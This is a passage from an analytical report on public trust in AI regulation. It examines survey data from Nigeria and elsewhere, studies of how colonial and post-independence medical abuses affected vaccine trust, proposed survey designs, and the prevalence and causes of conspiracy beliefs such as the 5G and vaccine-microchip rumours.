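One finding from Afrobarometer seems to contradict the argument about fear. Okello and colleagues found that trust in presidents and courts was higher where more people felt free to say what they think, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.51. This must be a pattern among countries, although they present it as one among citizens. Their correlation of 0.30 between free speech and trust in parliament was not statistically significant, which is plausible with 38 countries but would be impossible for a simple correlation across 50,961 interviews.

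Both findings can be true. Governments that silence people often treat them badly in other ways, which lowers real trust, but fear leads people to overstate their trust, which hides part of the drop. Tannenberg also found that people who suspected the government was behind the survey were less likely to say they had to watch what they said about politics. Some respondents may therefore have overstated both their freedom and their trust. If so, comparisons between countries make repressive governments look more trusted than they are.

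### Why did Nigerians trust other powers more than Nigeria?

The result may reflect real confidence among Nigerians in how the United States, China and the EU regulate AI, or these powers may only have looked good compared with Nigeria's own government.

Nigerians have reasons to judge their country harshly. Most (83%) distrusted the election commission, and 55% told Afrobarometer that their last national election was not free and fair or had major problems. Only half felt free to say what they thought, so fear may have inflated Pew's figure for trust in Nigeria. Nervous respondents have a reason to praise Nigeria but not China, so the real gap between trust in the two countries could be wider than the published 33 points.

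Nigerians trusted their own country to regulate AI more than Americans, Japanese, Brazilians, Italians, Argentines or Greeks trusted theirs, so their trust at home was not exceptionally low. Their high trust in foreign powers was much more unusual. In the median country, trust at home was 18 points higher than trust in the United States, while in Nigeria it was 33 points lower. Compared with the median country, Nigerians' trust at home was 9 points lower, but their trust was 42 points higher in the United States, 52 points higher in China and 19 points higher in the EU.

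People who distrust their own country or its institutions don't necessarily trust foreign powers to regulate AI. Only 22% of Greeks trusted Greece to do so, but no more than 38% trusted any of the foreign powers. Brazilians and Argentines also had little trust in either their own countries or the foreign powers. South Africans distrusted their election commission almost as much as Ghanaians and Mozambicans distrusted theirs, yet they trusted South Africa on AI more than they trusted China, the United States or the EU.

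The Nigerian result therefore probably reflects goodwill towards foreign powers more than anger at Nigeria's government. But it is weak evidence that Nigerians trust how those powers regulate AI. When Pew conducted the survey, the EU had a comprehensive AI law, China had binding rules for particular uses such as chatbots, and the United States had no general federal law. Nigerians rated China and the United States equally and the EU slightly lower. People who knew and cared about these laws would be very unlikely to rate the three this way.

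The word "effectively" in the question may have raised trust in the United States and China, which make most of the world's leading AI models. A student in Ibadan who uses ChatGPT and a Chinese phone could reasonably assume that the two governments know how to control them. Younger Nigerians, who have heard more about AI, were also more trusting. Among those under 35, 82% trusted the United States and 81% trusted China, compared with 65% and 69% of those aged 50 and over.

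Pew's individual-level data could help settle the question. If Nigerians who distrust Nigeria are more likely than others to trust the United States, disappointment at home probably explains some of that trust. If they are less likely to, the answers probably reflect how trusting people are in general. The published totals show only that at least 33% of Nigerian adults trusted the United States without trusting Nigeria, and that at least 16% trusted the United States while actively distrusting Nigeria.

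Pew also did not specify where each power would regulate AI. Someone in Nigeria may trust the US government to regulate American companies without wanting it to write Nigeria's rules.

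## Does the history of colonial medicine affect trust in AI?

In Pew's 2025 survey, 79% of Nigerians trusted the United States to regulate AI. Some writers on AI ethics would not predict this, because they expect Africans to be wary of technology from abroad. They argue that colonial doctors, and later foreign companies and governments, harmed people in Africa and Asia in the name of medicine. In their view, families remembered this and learned to distrust what outsiders bring, so they will distrust AI too.

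*Global AI Ethics* (2019) describes a "continuing legacy of distrust" in Africa and raises the question of what this legacy means for AI developers. *Navigating algorithm bias in AI* states, as its authors' perspective, that past exploitation influences how Africans perceive AI.

Economists have good evidence that medical abuse can make people distrust and avoid medicine, in one case for decades. Almost nobody has studied whether that distrust spreads to AI.

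In interviews, people talk about past abuse. In *Towards a Science of Community Stakeholder Engagement in Biomedical HIV Prevention Trials*, a South African activist described a belief that researchers were using Africans as "guinea pigs", and an Indian health worker doubted that an early safety trial had ever taken place. But we can't tell from interviews how many people think this way or whether it changes what they do. Large studies are rare. According to *Quantifiable Cross-cultural Research on Medical Mistrust is Necessary*, one review found that only 1% of quantitative studies of medical mistrust used a sample from outside the United States. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a few papers.

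### Forced treatment in French Central Africa

Sleeping sickness is a deadly parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies. Between 1921 and 1956, French military teams toured villages in Cameroon and in what are now the Central African Republic, Chad, Gabon and the Republic of Congo to treat and prevent the disease. They examined villagers by force, often at gunpoint, and took blood and spinal fluid. In 1928 alone they examined 663,971 people in Cameroon.

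For years the teams injected people with atoxyl, whether or not they were known to have sleeping sickness. The drug, an arsenic compound, left up to 20% of patients partly or completely blind. Doctors considered a later drug, Lomidine, too dangerous for Europeans. It sometimes caused gangrene and death, and it turned out not to prevent sleeping sickness.

Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, tested whether people in the places that the teams visited most still avoid medicine. They digitised hundreds of tables from French military archives to find out where the teams went in each of 30 years. A region's exposure is the number of years in which it had a visit, divided by 30. They then matched these figures to household health surveys from 1994 to 2014 and estimated an equation of this form:

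outcome = γ × exposure + controls

One outcome was the share of nine standard vaccine doses that a child under five had received. The other was whether an adult refused a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV. Lowes and Montero use refusal as a sign of distrust in medicine. The controls include climate, malaria, early rates of sleeping sickness, the slave trade, Christian missions, schooling and wealth.

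The French did not choose villages at random, so a simple comparison could mislead. It would understate the harm the teams did if they avoided hostile villages, and overstate it if they concentrated on people who already distrusted outsiders. Lowes and Montero therefore looked for an "instrument", meaning something that influenced where the teams went but had no other effect on how people see medicine today.

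Lowes and Montero predicted each region's visits by French medical teams from how well its soil suits cassava compared with millet. Villagers soak cassava in rivers, where tsetse flies live. Cassava also yields more calories per acre, so farmers clear less of the bush that shelters the flies. Regions with soil better suited to cassava therefore had more sleeping sickness and more visits. Lowes and Montero then related the predicted visits to the outcomes. The table gives the effect of 15 years of visits, with 95% margins calculated from their standard errors.

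| Effect of 15 years of visits, in percentage points | Simple comparison | Using the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine doses received (average 53%) | −5.8 (−10.1 to −1.5) | −12.6 (−27 to +2) |
| Blood tests refused (average 4.8%) | +5.4 (+2.6 to +8.2) | +8.2 (+2.4 to +14.0) |

Cameroon provides a check on the instrument because Britain and France divided it after the First World War, and the British ran no such campaigns in their part. Within 50 kilometres of the old border, places with good cassava soil had fewer vaccinations and more refusals on the French side, but soil made no difference on the British side. If cassava affected people's health habits in another way, such as through diet or income, the pattern should have appeared on both sides.

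The evidence is firmer for blood tests than for vaccination. Lowes and Montero call both instrumental-variable estimates significant, but the margin of error for vaccination includes zero.

The instrument-based estimate for blood tests also looks too large to hold everywhere. At the average respondent's exposure of 0.42, the estimate implies that the campaigns account for 6.8 percentage points of refusals, but only 4.8% of people refused. In the raw figures near the Cameroonian border, 2.8% refused on the British side and 6.2% on the French side, which suggests a smaller effect, though British and French rule differed in other ways.

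*On the coloniality of global public health* criticises the study for conflating trust with health-seeking behaviour. The criticism is fair, and Lowes and Montero acknowledge that people might refuse a test for reasons other than distrust. Fear of an HIV diagnosis is unlikely to explain the refusals, because the result was much the same for anaemia tests alone. Distance from a clinic doesn't seem to explain them either. In Cameroon and Gabon, people in heavily visited areas were as likely as others to have a clinic nearby but less likely to have had any contact with one in the past year.

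Their caution about injections may also have been sensible, because the teams reused needles and epidemiologists have linked the campaigns to the spread of hepatitis C.

The damage seems to have been limited to medicine. World Bank health projects got worse ratings in areas with more exposure to colonial medicine, by about one step on the Bank's scale, from "moderately satisfactory" to "moderately unsatisfactory". Projects in other fields did no worse there. In Afrobarometer surveys in Cameroon and Gabon, people in those areas also reported no less trust in their neighbours, the police, the courts or the president.

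### Medical scandals after independence

The French campaigns were colonial in the strict sense, because a foreign power ruled the people its doctors treated. But the scandals people cite most often in Nigeria, India and Pakistan happened decades after independence.

During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the American company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, Trovan, on children at a hospital in Kano, in northern Nigeria. It gave 100 children Trovan and gave another 100 a standard drug, allegedly at a third of the recommended dose for most of the treatment. Five children in the Trovan group and six in the comparison group died, and parents reported paralysis and liver failure in others. Many parents said they had not known the treatment was an experiment. They thought their children were getting the usual medicine from Doctors Without Borders, which was working next door.

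Pfizer said that meningitis had killed the children who died in its trial. In the trial, 5.5% of patients died, compared with 10.7% of recorded cases in the whole epidemic, though the two groups may have differed. The death rates have no bearing on whether Pfizer obtained informed consent. A panel of experts hired by the Nigerian government found that it had not, and held Pfizer responsible for the deaths. Pfizer settled with Kano State in 2009 for a reported $75 million but never admitted wrongdoing, according to Unbias the News.

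The *Washington Post* broke the story in December 2000. In *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'*, Archibong and Annan (2023) used difference-in-differences to measure how parents reacted. They calculated how much vaccination changed among the children of Muslim mothers and subtracted the change among the children of other mothers. They focused on Muslims because the victims were Muslim and Muslim leaders led the protests.

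Vaccination rates for children born to Muslim mothers after the report fell relative to those for other mothers' children, by 6.7 percentage points for tuberculosis, 5.9 for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, 5.3 for measles and 4 for polio. Educated mothers accounted for most of the fall, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Muslim mothers did not change how they sought other health care, such as where they went for care in pregnancy.

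These estimates call for some caution. The survey data have a gap for children born between 1991 and 1997, and Archibong and Annan left out births from the years between the trial and the newspaper report, so in effect they compare children born by 1990 with children born after 2000. They control for changes that affected everyone in a state, but outcomes for Muslims and Christians in the same state could have diverged for other reasons.

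Their later births also include children born in the years of the polio boycott. In 2003, Muslim leaders in northern Nigeria urged parents to refuse the polio vaccine, amid rumours that it spread HIV and made girls infertile. Archibong and Annan count five participating states, while The Day's *In this Nigerian city, Pfizer phobia looms over the vaccine rollout* (2021) counts three. The boycott ended in 2004, after federal officials worked with religious leaders to show that the vaccine was safe. Kano resumed vaccination with doses from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. By then, polio had risen by about 30%.

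Trovan was one of several causes of the boycott. Some supporters cited the trial in interviews, but northern politicians were also at odds with Nigeria's president, who was from the south, and the United States had just invaded Iraq. One man said, "We cannot trust the white man or our federal government."

The memory of the trial has lasted. In 2021, a 19-year-old tailor in Kano, born after it took place, told The Day about Pfizer: "If I had an enemy, I would not let him take their drugs."

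Pakistan provides the best evidence of how quickly trust can fall. In early 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive there as a cover for collecting DNA from the children in the compound. The *Guardian* revealed this in July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that the polio vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and now they could also call vaccinators spies with some plausibility.

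Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, studied 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's vaccination card. They compared children born before and after the news, in districts where Islamist parties had won many votes in 2008 and in districts where they had won few:

vaccinated = β × (born after the news × Islamist vote share) + district, birth-month and age effects

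Vaccination rates fell by 23–39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th percentile. These are relative falls, so a 30% fall from a rate of 60% would be 18 percentage points. They don't measure the national fall, because the birth-month effects absorb any change that affected all districts equally.

In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination looked much the same before and after the news, so the CIA's ruse by itself seems to have done little damage where few people were open to the Taliban's message. Vaccination fell more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour about sterilisation, and it fell most where many people relied on religious leaders or word of mouth instead of mainstream media. Health workers kept up vaccination drives equally in both kinds of district, so a lack of vaccines doesn't explain the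 result. Unlike the Nigerian mothers, Pakistani parents also became less likely to take sick children to a qualified doctor.

The Indian case involved vaccines that regulators had already licensed. In 2009, PATH, an American non-profit, began a study with the Indian Council of Medical Research and two state governments on how best to deliver vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. The Gates Foundation funded the study. Health workers vaccinated more than 23,000 girls aged 10 to 14 in Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat. Seven of the girls died, and the Indian government halted the study in April 2010.

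Official investigators concluded that the vaccines were very unlikely to have caused the deaths, which included a drowning and a snakebite. But they found serious faults in how the study obtained consent. Hostel wardens and teachers, for instance, had signed forms for many girls whose parents knew nothing about it. A parliamentary committee condemned PATH in 2013, and PATH disputed its findings.

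Nobody seems to have measured whether the affair made Indian parents less willing to vaccinate their children. When the small state of Sikkim offered HPV vaccination to girls in 2018, more than nine in ten received it, so any such effect was not nationwide.

| Event | Who was responsible | Colonial? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping-sickness campaigns, 1921–56 | French military doctors | Yes | More refusals of blood tests, probably fewer vaccinations |
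| Trovan trial, 1996 | American company | No | Vaccination by Muslim mothers down 4 to 7 points |
| Polio boycott, 2003–04 | Northern Nigerian leaders | No | Polio up by about 30% |
| HPV vaccine study, 2009–10 | American non-profit, Indian agencies | No | None found |
| CIA vaccination ruse, 2011 | American intelligence agency | No | Vaccination down 23% to 39% in Islamist-leaning districts, relative to others |

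"Colonial history" is too loose an explanation of the distrust. Only one of these five events took place under colonial rule, and one was a refusal of medicine rather than an abuse of it. Most of the people responsible for the later scandals came from the United States, which never ruled Nigeria, India or Pakistan, and parents seem to have reacted more to news reports and sermons than to memories of empire. Critics often call these scandals neocolonial because rich outsiders took risks with poor people's children, which may be fair as a moral judgement.

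### Why trust in vaccines is still high

Polls on vaccines suggest that medical abuse did not make whole countries distrustful. The 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor, which Gallup conducted in more than 140 countries for a British health foundation, found that 95% of people in South Asia and 92% in Eastern Africa agreed that vaccines were safe, compared with 79% worldwide and 59% in Western Europe.

Attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines followed a similar pattern. *COVID-19 vaccine acceptance and hesitancy in low- and middle-income countries* (Solís Arce et al., 2021) combined surveys from ten such countries, including India, Nepal, Nigeria, Pakistan, Rwanda and Uganda. On average, 80% of respondents said they would take a vaccine, compared with 65% in the United States and 30% in Russia. Hardly anyone could get a vaccine at the time, so the surveys measured only intentions.

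Pakistanis apparently didn't become unusually protective of their DNA either, although the CIA had been trying to collect DNA there. *Towards equitable and trustworthy genomics research* cites a survey that asked roughly 37,000 people in 22 countries whom they would trust with their DNA and health information. Pakistan was among the four most trusting countries, along with India, China and the United Kingdom. Germany, Poland, Russia and Egypt were the least trusting. The survey was online, so it probably missed many of the parents who had listened to the Taliban.

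Trust can be high across a country even where abuse has damaged it locally, because most people were never exposed to the abuse or did not react to it. The drop in the national average is roughly the share of people affected multiplied by the average drop among them. Muslims made up 57% of the Nigerian sample, and their vaccination rates fell by 4 to 7 points, so the national rate would have fallen by only 2 to 4 points. Even in Central Africa, where the history was much worse, more than 95% of people agreed to the blood test, although the campaigns may have doubled the number who refused.

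Polls also measure stated opinion, which can differ from what people do when offered a vaccine. A mother may agree that vaccines are safe because she has seen measles kill, or out of courtesy to the interviewer, and still send away a vaccinator she doesn't know. In Western Europe, where few people now see such diseases, it is easy to be sceptical.

Small pockets of vaccine refusal matter a great deal for infectious diseases. Polio can survive in a few districts and spread again from there, which is how a boycott in a handful of states set back a worldwide campaign. AI has no obvious equivalent. If 5% of Cameroonians refused to use a chatbot, the other 95% could keep using it, and a government could still pass safety rules.

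### From medicine to AI

How distrust of medicine affects trust in AI depends on what people concluded from the abuse. If Cameroonian villagers concluded that medical teams were dangerous, their grandchildren might distrust a computer's diagnosis but trust a translation app. If people in Kano concluded that Americans wished them harm, they might avoid ChatGPT as well. If they concluded that their own government would not protect them from foreigners, they might doubt a Nigerian AI regulator.

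The Central African evidence favours the narrow lesson, that colonial medicine made people distrust medicine rather than outsiders in general. Lowes and Montero's finding on World Bank projects is perhaps the most relevant, because the Bank is a powerful outsider that brings in foreign money and expertise. If people in the areas most exposed to colonial medicine had come to distrust outsiders in general, road and railway projects would probably have done worse there too, but only health projects did. This evidence is indirect, since the success of a road depends less on public trust than the success of a vaccination drive.

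In Pakistan, distrust spread from vaccines to doctors, which is some evidence that distrust can spread beyond its original target. But it apparently took a political movement to spread it. Preachers or politicians who campaigned against AI could spread distrust of it in the same way, whether or not their followers had any history of medical abuse.

Distrust left by colonial medicine is most likely to reappear in attitudes to medical AI. *Nteasee*, a study of AI for health in Africa by Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2024), comes closest to testing this. The researchers surveyed 672 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa and interviewed 50 experts on health and AI. Google paid for the study and employed nearly all the researchers.

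The experts often said that colonialism made Africans suspicious of AI. A Nigerian doctor, for example, said people viewed things from the Global North "with a lot of skepticism". The public was much less suspicious. Between 74% and 78% said they would likely trust a diagnosis or other health intervention that used AI or machine learning, and 72% thought AI was likely to be a force for "health empowerment" in their country.

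Two-thirds (66%) of the same respondents thought AI would empower rich countries at Africa's expense, and 45% saw at least some connection between AI and colonialism. Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues examined the same survey in *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* and stressed that most of the public saw no direct link. Many people who saw a connection must still have been willing to trust medical AI, because if 74% trusted it and 45% saw a connection with colonialism, at least 19% did both.

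Asiedu and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They described a project that would collect health data to build AI tools, and told a random half of respondents that an international organisation, HealthMax, was running it and the other half that a local organisation, HealthMax Afrique, was. People rated the local version slightly better, by about five points on average, and fewer of them had high privacy concerns about it (46% against 56%). The two groups' ratings of exploitation and "data colonization" did not differ significantly.

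With about 336 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference between them is around 7.5 points. The gap in privacy concerns is therefore probably real, though it was the largest of several gaps tested. The study could easily have missed a modest effect on fears of exploitation.

The survey's sample is a bigger problem. Respondents answered online and had to have finished secondary school, read complex English very well and know at least something about AI, so they were unlikely to include farmers whose families had bad experiences with doctors. None of the five countries was a French colony, so the survey doesn't overlap with Lowes and Montero's map. It included Nigerians, but the published results don't separate Kano from Lagos or Muslims from Christians.

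The survey therefore suggests that educated, connected Africans trust medical AI despite knowing about colonialism. But the claim is that people from places with a history of medical abuse trust it less than people from places without one, and the survey can't test that. No published study seems to have made that comparison for medical AI or for AI in general.

Related research on health data has had other aims. E4S (2025), a Swiss research centre, studied when cancer patients in Nigeria would share personal data to make AI fairer, focusing on perceived benefits, stigma and transparency.

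Use of medical AI would be a poor guide to trust in it, because so few people have been offered it. According to *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Diagnosis in Congolese Hospitals*, fewer than 10% of African hospitals have adopted AI, and the obstacles include broken equipment, poor maintenance and a lack of regulation. If a patient in Kinshasa has never had an X-ray read by AI, the most likely reason is that nearby hospitals can't provide it.

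### How to test the link directly

Researchers could study whether the history of colonial medicine affects trust in AI by adding questions about AI to a face-to-face survey in Cameroon and Gabon, where Afrobarometer already works. They could then match each respondent's location to the number of years in which French medical teams visited it, because Lowes and Montero have published their data and code.

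The questions would have to describe specific uses, since many respondents will not have heard of AI. One might be about a computer program that checks an X-ray for tuberculosis, another about a program that advises farmers on planting. Researchers could then estimate:

trust = a + b × exposure + c × (exposure × medical) + controls

"Medical" is 1 for the question about X-rays and 0 for the one about planting, and the controls would include an indicator for question type. If the old campaigns lowered trust in AI generally, b should be negative. If they affected only medical AI, b should be close to zero and c negative. If both are close to zero, the distrust does not carry over to AI. A question about ordinary injections would test whether the survey can detect the known effect on trust in medicine. If it can't, we couldn't expect it to detect an effect on trust in AI.

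A randomized experiment within the survey could test whether the program's origin affects trust. Some respondents would hear that the program came from France, others that it came from the United States or a Cameroonian university, and the rest would hear nothing about its origin. If memories of the campaigns affect trust, the French label should reduce it more in the places that French teams visited often.

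The survey would need to be large, because finding no gap in a small one would be weak evidence that none exists. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d between equal halves of a sample, each half needs about 2 × p(1 − p) × (2.8/d)² independent interviews, where p is the proportion being compared. For a five-point gap and p at one half, that is about 1,570 per half. With a design effect of 1.9, as in the World Risk Poll's worked example, the total comes to about 6,000 interviews, or five Afrobarometer samples of 1,200. The true number is probably higher, because exposure varies by region rather than by individual.

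Researchers could also observe what people do, as Lowes and Montero did with the blood test. They could offer free eye screening, telling a random half of people that software would read the image and the other half that a nurse would. Comparing how many people refused each version in exposed and unexposed places would give better evidence than stated trust. Registration rates for digital identity schemes, which often take fingerprints or facial photographs, might be another measure if people could refuse without losing access to services.

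Repeating the comparison along the old border in Cameroon would be harder. Separatists and the army have been fighting in the formerly British regions since 2017, so people there now have other reasons to distrust outsiders and the state.

Nigeria and Pakistan offer weaker tests. No pollster asked about AI before the Trovan story or the CIA's ruse became public, so researchers can't measure a change as they did with vaccination. They could compare Kano with similar northern cities, or Pakistani districts with high and low Islamist support, but these places differ in many other ways. And a national poll of 1,000 Nigerians would include fewer than 100 people from Kano State.

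## How do conspiracy beliefs affect views of AI?

A conspiracy belief is a belief, held without adequate evidence, that powerful people are plotting in secret. Powerful people do sometimes plot in secret, so believing in a plot isn't a mistake in itself. In early 2011, for example, anyone in Abbottabad who suspected the local vaccinators of working for the CIA would have been right, even though the suspicion would have sounded paranoid.

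Researchers often define conspiracy theories without requiring them to be unfounded. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, define them as assumptions that malicious groups cause important events by plotting in secret. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how to reduce such beliefs, used an even looser everyday meaning. Its instructions for sorting people's answers counted paranormal phenomena and unclear cases as conspiracy beliefs. Such loose definitions can group well-founded suspicions with fantasies.

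### Conspiracy belief or reasonable suspicion?

It helps to ask whether any evidence could change the believer's mind, how many people would have to keep the secret, and whether anyone has documented a similar plot before.

People who believe conspiracy theories are more open to evidence than their reputation suggests. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model that replied with evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so most of it remained. Someone who treats all contrary evidence as part of the cover-up cannot find out if they are wrong.

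A secret is harder to keep when more people know it, because any of them can reveal it. If each of n people independently has a chance p of talking in a given year, the secret lasts t years with probability (1 − p)^(nt). If p is one in a thousand, 20 people would have a 90% chance of keeping a secret for five years, while 10,000 people would have almost no chance. This is only a rough guide, because real conspirators don't decide independently and some may not know what they are working on.

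A suspicion is more reasonable, though still unproven, when something similar is known to have happened before. In YouGov's 2020 survey, 37% of South Africans thought that someone had created and spread the AIDS virus on purpose. There is no good evidence for this, but the apartheid government did run a secret chemical and biological weapons programme.

| Claim | What could settle it | Who would have to keep quiet | Precedent |
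|---|---|---|---|
| The CIA used vaccinators as cover in Pakistan | Testimony from those involved | A small team | Yes, spies often use cover jobs |
| 5G masts caused Covid-19 | Outbreaks in places without 5G | Engineers and virologists in rival countries | None |
| Covid-19 vaccines contain tracking chips | Laboratory analysis of a dose | Manufacturers, regulators and independent laboratories | None |
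| Governments use AI to watch citizens | Contracts, leaks and court records | Varies by programme | Yes, in many countries |

The last claim matters most for research on AI, because questionnaires sometimes count it as a conspiracy belief.

### How common are conspiracy beliefs?

In the summer of 2020, the polling company YouGov, with the University of Cambridge, interviewed more than 22,000 people in 21 countries about conspiracy theories. *Global update on attitudes to conspiracy theories* (Rogers de Waal, 2021) reports on a second survey, conducted in 23 countries in August and September 2021. The table shows the share who called each claim "definitely" or "probably" true. A dash means YouGov's articles give no national figure.

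| % of respondents | A secret group runs the world, 2020 | Same, 2021 | Vaccine side effects are hidden, 2020 | AIDS was spread on purpose, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 78 | 69 | 55 | 42 |
| Kenya | – | 72 | – | – |
| South Africa | 68 | 61 | 57 | 37 |
| India | – | about 50 | – | – |
| Mexico | 59 | 47 | – | – |
| Turkey | 57 | 45 | 48 | 40 |
| Greece | 56 | 42 | 39 | 24 |
| Spain | 55 | – | – | 23 |
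| United States | 37 | – | 33 | 19 |
| Britain | 28 | 18 | 19 | 7 |
| Denmark | 20 | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| Japan | 19 | 11 | – | – |

Conspiracy belief was highest in the African countries, but it was also common in Europe. In 2020, Spaniards and Greeks were about as likely as Turks to believe in a secret world government. In an earlier survey, around a third of people in Britain and France thought their government was hiding the truth about immigration, according to the University of Cambridge's *Brexit and Trump voters more likely to believe in conspiracy theories*.

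Whether people believe a conspiracy theory also depends on who is accused. In 2021, 73% of Americans who had voted for Donald Trump believed that fraudsters had stolen the 2020 election from him, compared with 9% of Joe Biden's voters. But 75% of Biden's voters believed that Trump's team had knowingly worked with the Russian government in 2016, compared with 6% of Trump's. The second belief had better evidence, since investigators documented many contacts between Trump's team and Russians, though they did not establish a criminal conspiracy.

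Belief in a secret world government fell by 7 to 14 points between 2020 and 2021 in all eight countries with a figure for both years. A change in the wording or the samples is a more likely explanation than Danes, Nigerians and Mexicans all changing their minds by similar amounts in one year. The ranking of countries is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Do the surveys exaggerate?

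YouGov interviews people online, and it is hard to tell which way this skews its figures for Kenya, Nigeria and India. People who are online tend to be better educated, and better-educated people are usually less likely to believe conspiracy theories, but people who are online also see more rumours on social media.

Careless answers can distort any online poll. If a share k of respondents click at random between true and false, and a share t of the rest believe the claim, the measured share of believers will be t(1 − k) + k/2. With k at 10%, a belief held by 5% of people appears to be held by 9.5%. But random clicking pulls every result towards 50%, so it can't explain Kenya's 72%.

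Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, can push a survey result above 50%. Researchers measure it by showing half of the respondents a claim, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and the other half its opposite. If nobody agreed out of habit, both versions would give the same share of believers. In the American experiments in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, the gap was about 12 points on a low-quality online platform and 5 on a better panel. If the habit affects both versions equally, the usual wording overstates belief by half the gap, or about 6 points on the first and 2.5 on the second.

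Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, may be larger in countries where nobody has measured it. India may be an example. Its respondents were more likely than those in any other country surveyed to say that the 2020 American election was stolen from Trump. Some may have admired him, but many probably had no view on American vote counting and simply agreed. Even so, acquiescence would have to inflate the Kenyan figure by 54 points more than the British one to explain the whole difference between the two countries. Some believers also hide their views from pollsters out of embarrassment, which lowers the figures.

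High levels of suspicion in Africa are not just a product of online polling. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *COVID-19 Vaccine Confidence in Africa* describes a survey for Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, in which interviewers spoke to at least 1,000 adults in each of 15 countries, face to face or by telephone, between August and December 2020. Devex's *Mixed views from Africa CDC vaccine perceptions survey* reports that 49% believed a foreign actor had planned Covid-19, and 45% that vaccine trials were using Africans as guinea pigs. But slides published by IANPHI (2021), an association of public health institutes, show that the interviewers read out statements and asked whether each was true or false, so acquiescence may have inflated these figures too.

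These beliefs also predicted people's intentions poorly. In ORB International's *African perceptions on COVID-19 vaccines*, nearly half of respondents thought a foreign actor had planned the pandemic, but only a minority intended to refuse vaccination.

### Corruption, freedom and income

People in badly governed countries have more reason to suspect a plot. Corruption is a conspiracy, since officials and businesspeople secretly agree to take public money. A Nigerian who has read about several such schemes may reasonably think another is likely, although that is very different from believing in a secret world government.

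The YouGov figures fit this explanation. Across the ten countries with a 2021 figure in the table, belief in a secret group correlates at −0.93 with scores on Transparency International's 2021 corruption index, where higher scores mean cleaner government. That overstates the link, because YouGov's article mainly names countries with very high or very low belief. Without Britain, Denmark and Japan, the correlation weakens to −0.62, and chance could easily produce a correlation of that size among the seven remaining countries.

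*Free from conspiracies*, a set of five psychological studies, found more conspiracy belief in less free societies. Free countries also tend to have less corruption, so comparing countries can't easily separate the effects of freedom and corruption. But the studies also found that individuals who thought their society was freer believed fewer conspiracy theories, and that leading people to see a society as freer reduced their conspiracy beliefs. These findings are better evidence than the country comparisons that bad government itself makes people suspicious.

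The evidence on income is weaker. *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* cites research linking these beliefs to national wealth and inequality, but argues that the quality of a country's democracy also matters. Income alone doesn't determine how countries rank, since South Africa has about three times India's income per person, yet South Africans were more likely than Indians to believe in a secret world government.

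### 5G and the South African masts

In January 2021, during South Africa's second wave of Covid-19, a rumour spread that 5G mobile phone masts were making people ill. The rumour had circulated in other countries since early 2020. Radio waves can't create or carry a virus, and Covid-19 spread widely in places that had no 5G.

The rumour linking 5G to the pandemic spread mostly on social media, but at least one public official also repeated it. Briefly News' *5G Tower attacks believed to be the result of fake Covid-19 info* reports that a councillor from the governing African National Congress had claimed such a link. On 5 and 6 January, arsonists burned masts in Umlazi, KwaMashu and Ntuzuma, townships around Durban. East Coast Radio's *5G towers destroyed in KZN over 'unfounded' claims linked to COVID-19 pandemic* reported three burned masts, while BusinessLIVE's *Covid-19 conspiracy theory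 is ‘fake’, says Icasa head Keabetswe Modimoeng* (2021) reported about four. The masts belonged to the phone companies Vodacom and MTN. According to Cape Town Etc, MTN said its burnt masts were not 5G masts.

The authorities responded within days. The communications minister condemned the burnings on 7 January and urged the police to arrest those responsible. On 11 January, the head of the telecommunications regulator called the theory baseless. The provincial premier then arranged to inspect the damage on 15 January and hold a public webinar where experts would answer questions about 5G, according to the South African Government (2021).

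The arsonists' motives are less certain than the headlines suggest. Gilbert (2021) reports in *Vodacom, MTN towers burnt in SA by alleged 5G conspiracy theorists* that Vodacom said it had evidence that disinformation was behind the burnings. But McLeod (2021), in *MTN, Vodacom towers torched; 5G conspiracy link flagged*, called the 5G conspiracy theory only a possible cause, and the other reports don't quote anyone who took part.

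Britain had more of these attacks than Durban. Bennett's *5G cell towers in the front line* reports that in 2020, arsonists and vandals damaged 33 British masts, and 39 engineers from the phone company BT were abused or assaulted. Yet Britons were among the least likely people in the YouGov surveys to believe conspiracy theories. A few determined believers can do a lot of damage even where most people are sceptical, so regulators can't judge the danger from the national average level of belief.

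### Microchips in vaccines

The rumour that Covid-19 vaccines contain tracking microchips grew partly out of a remark by Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a major funder of vaccines. In March 2020, he wrote that people would eventually have digital certificates showing who had recovered or been vaccinated. Social media users misrepresented these certificates as microchip implants.

Other versions of the vaccine conspiracy theory were religious. In December 2020, South Africa's chief justice, Mogoeng Mogoeng, publicly prayed against any vaccine meant to put "666" into people's lives and corrupt their DNA. In the Book of Revelation, 666 is the number of the beast, an agent of Satan. Scientists criticised him, and health agencies in several countries published the vaccines' ingredients and said the vaccines contained no chips.

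*Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) describes a rumour that vaccines secretly inject AI nanotechnology into patients. This rumour might make people more wary of AI in medicine than of AI in general, but the polls on AI don't include questions about it.

### Kenya's digital identity number

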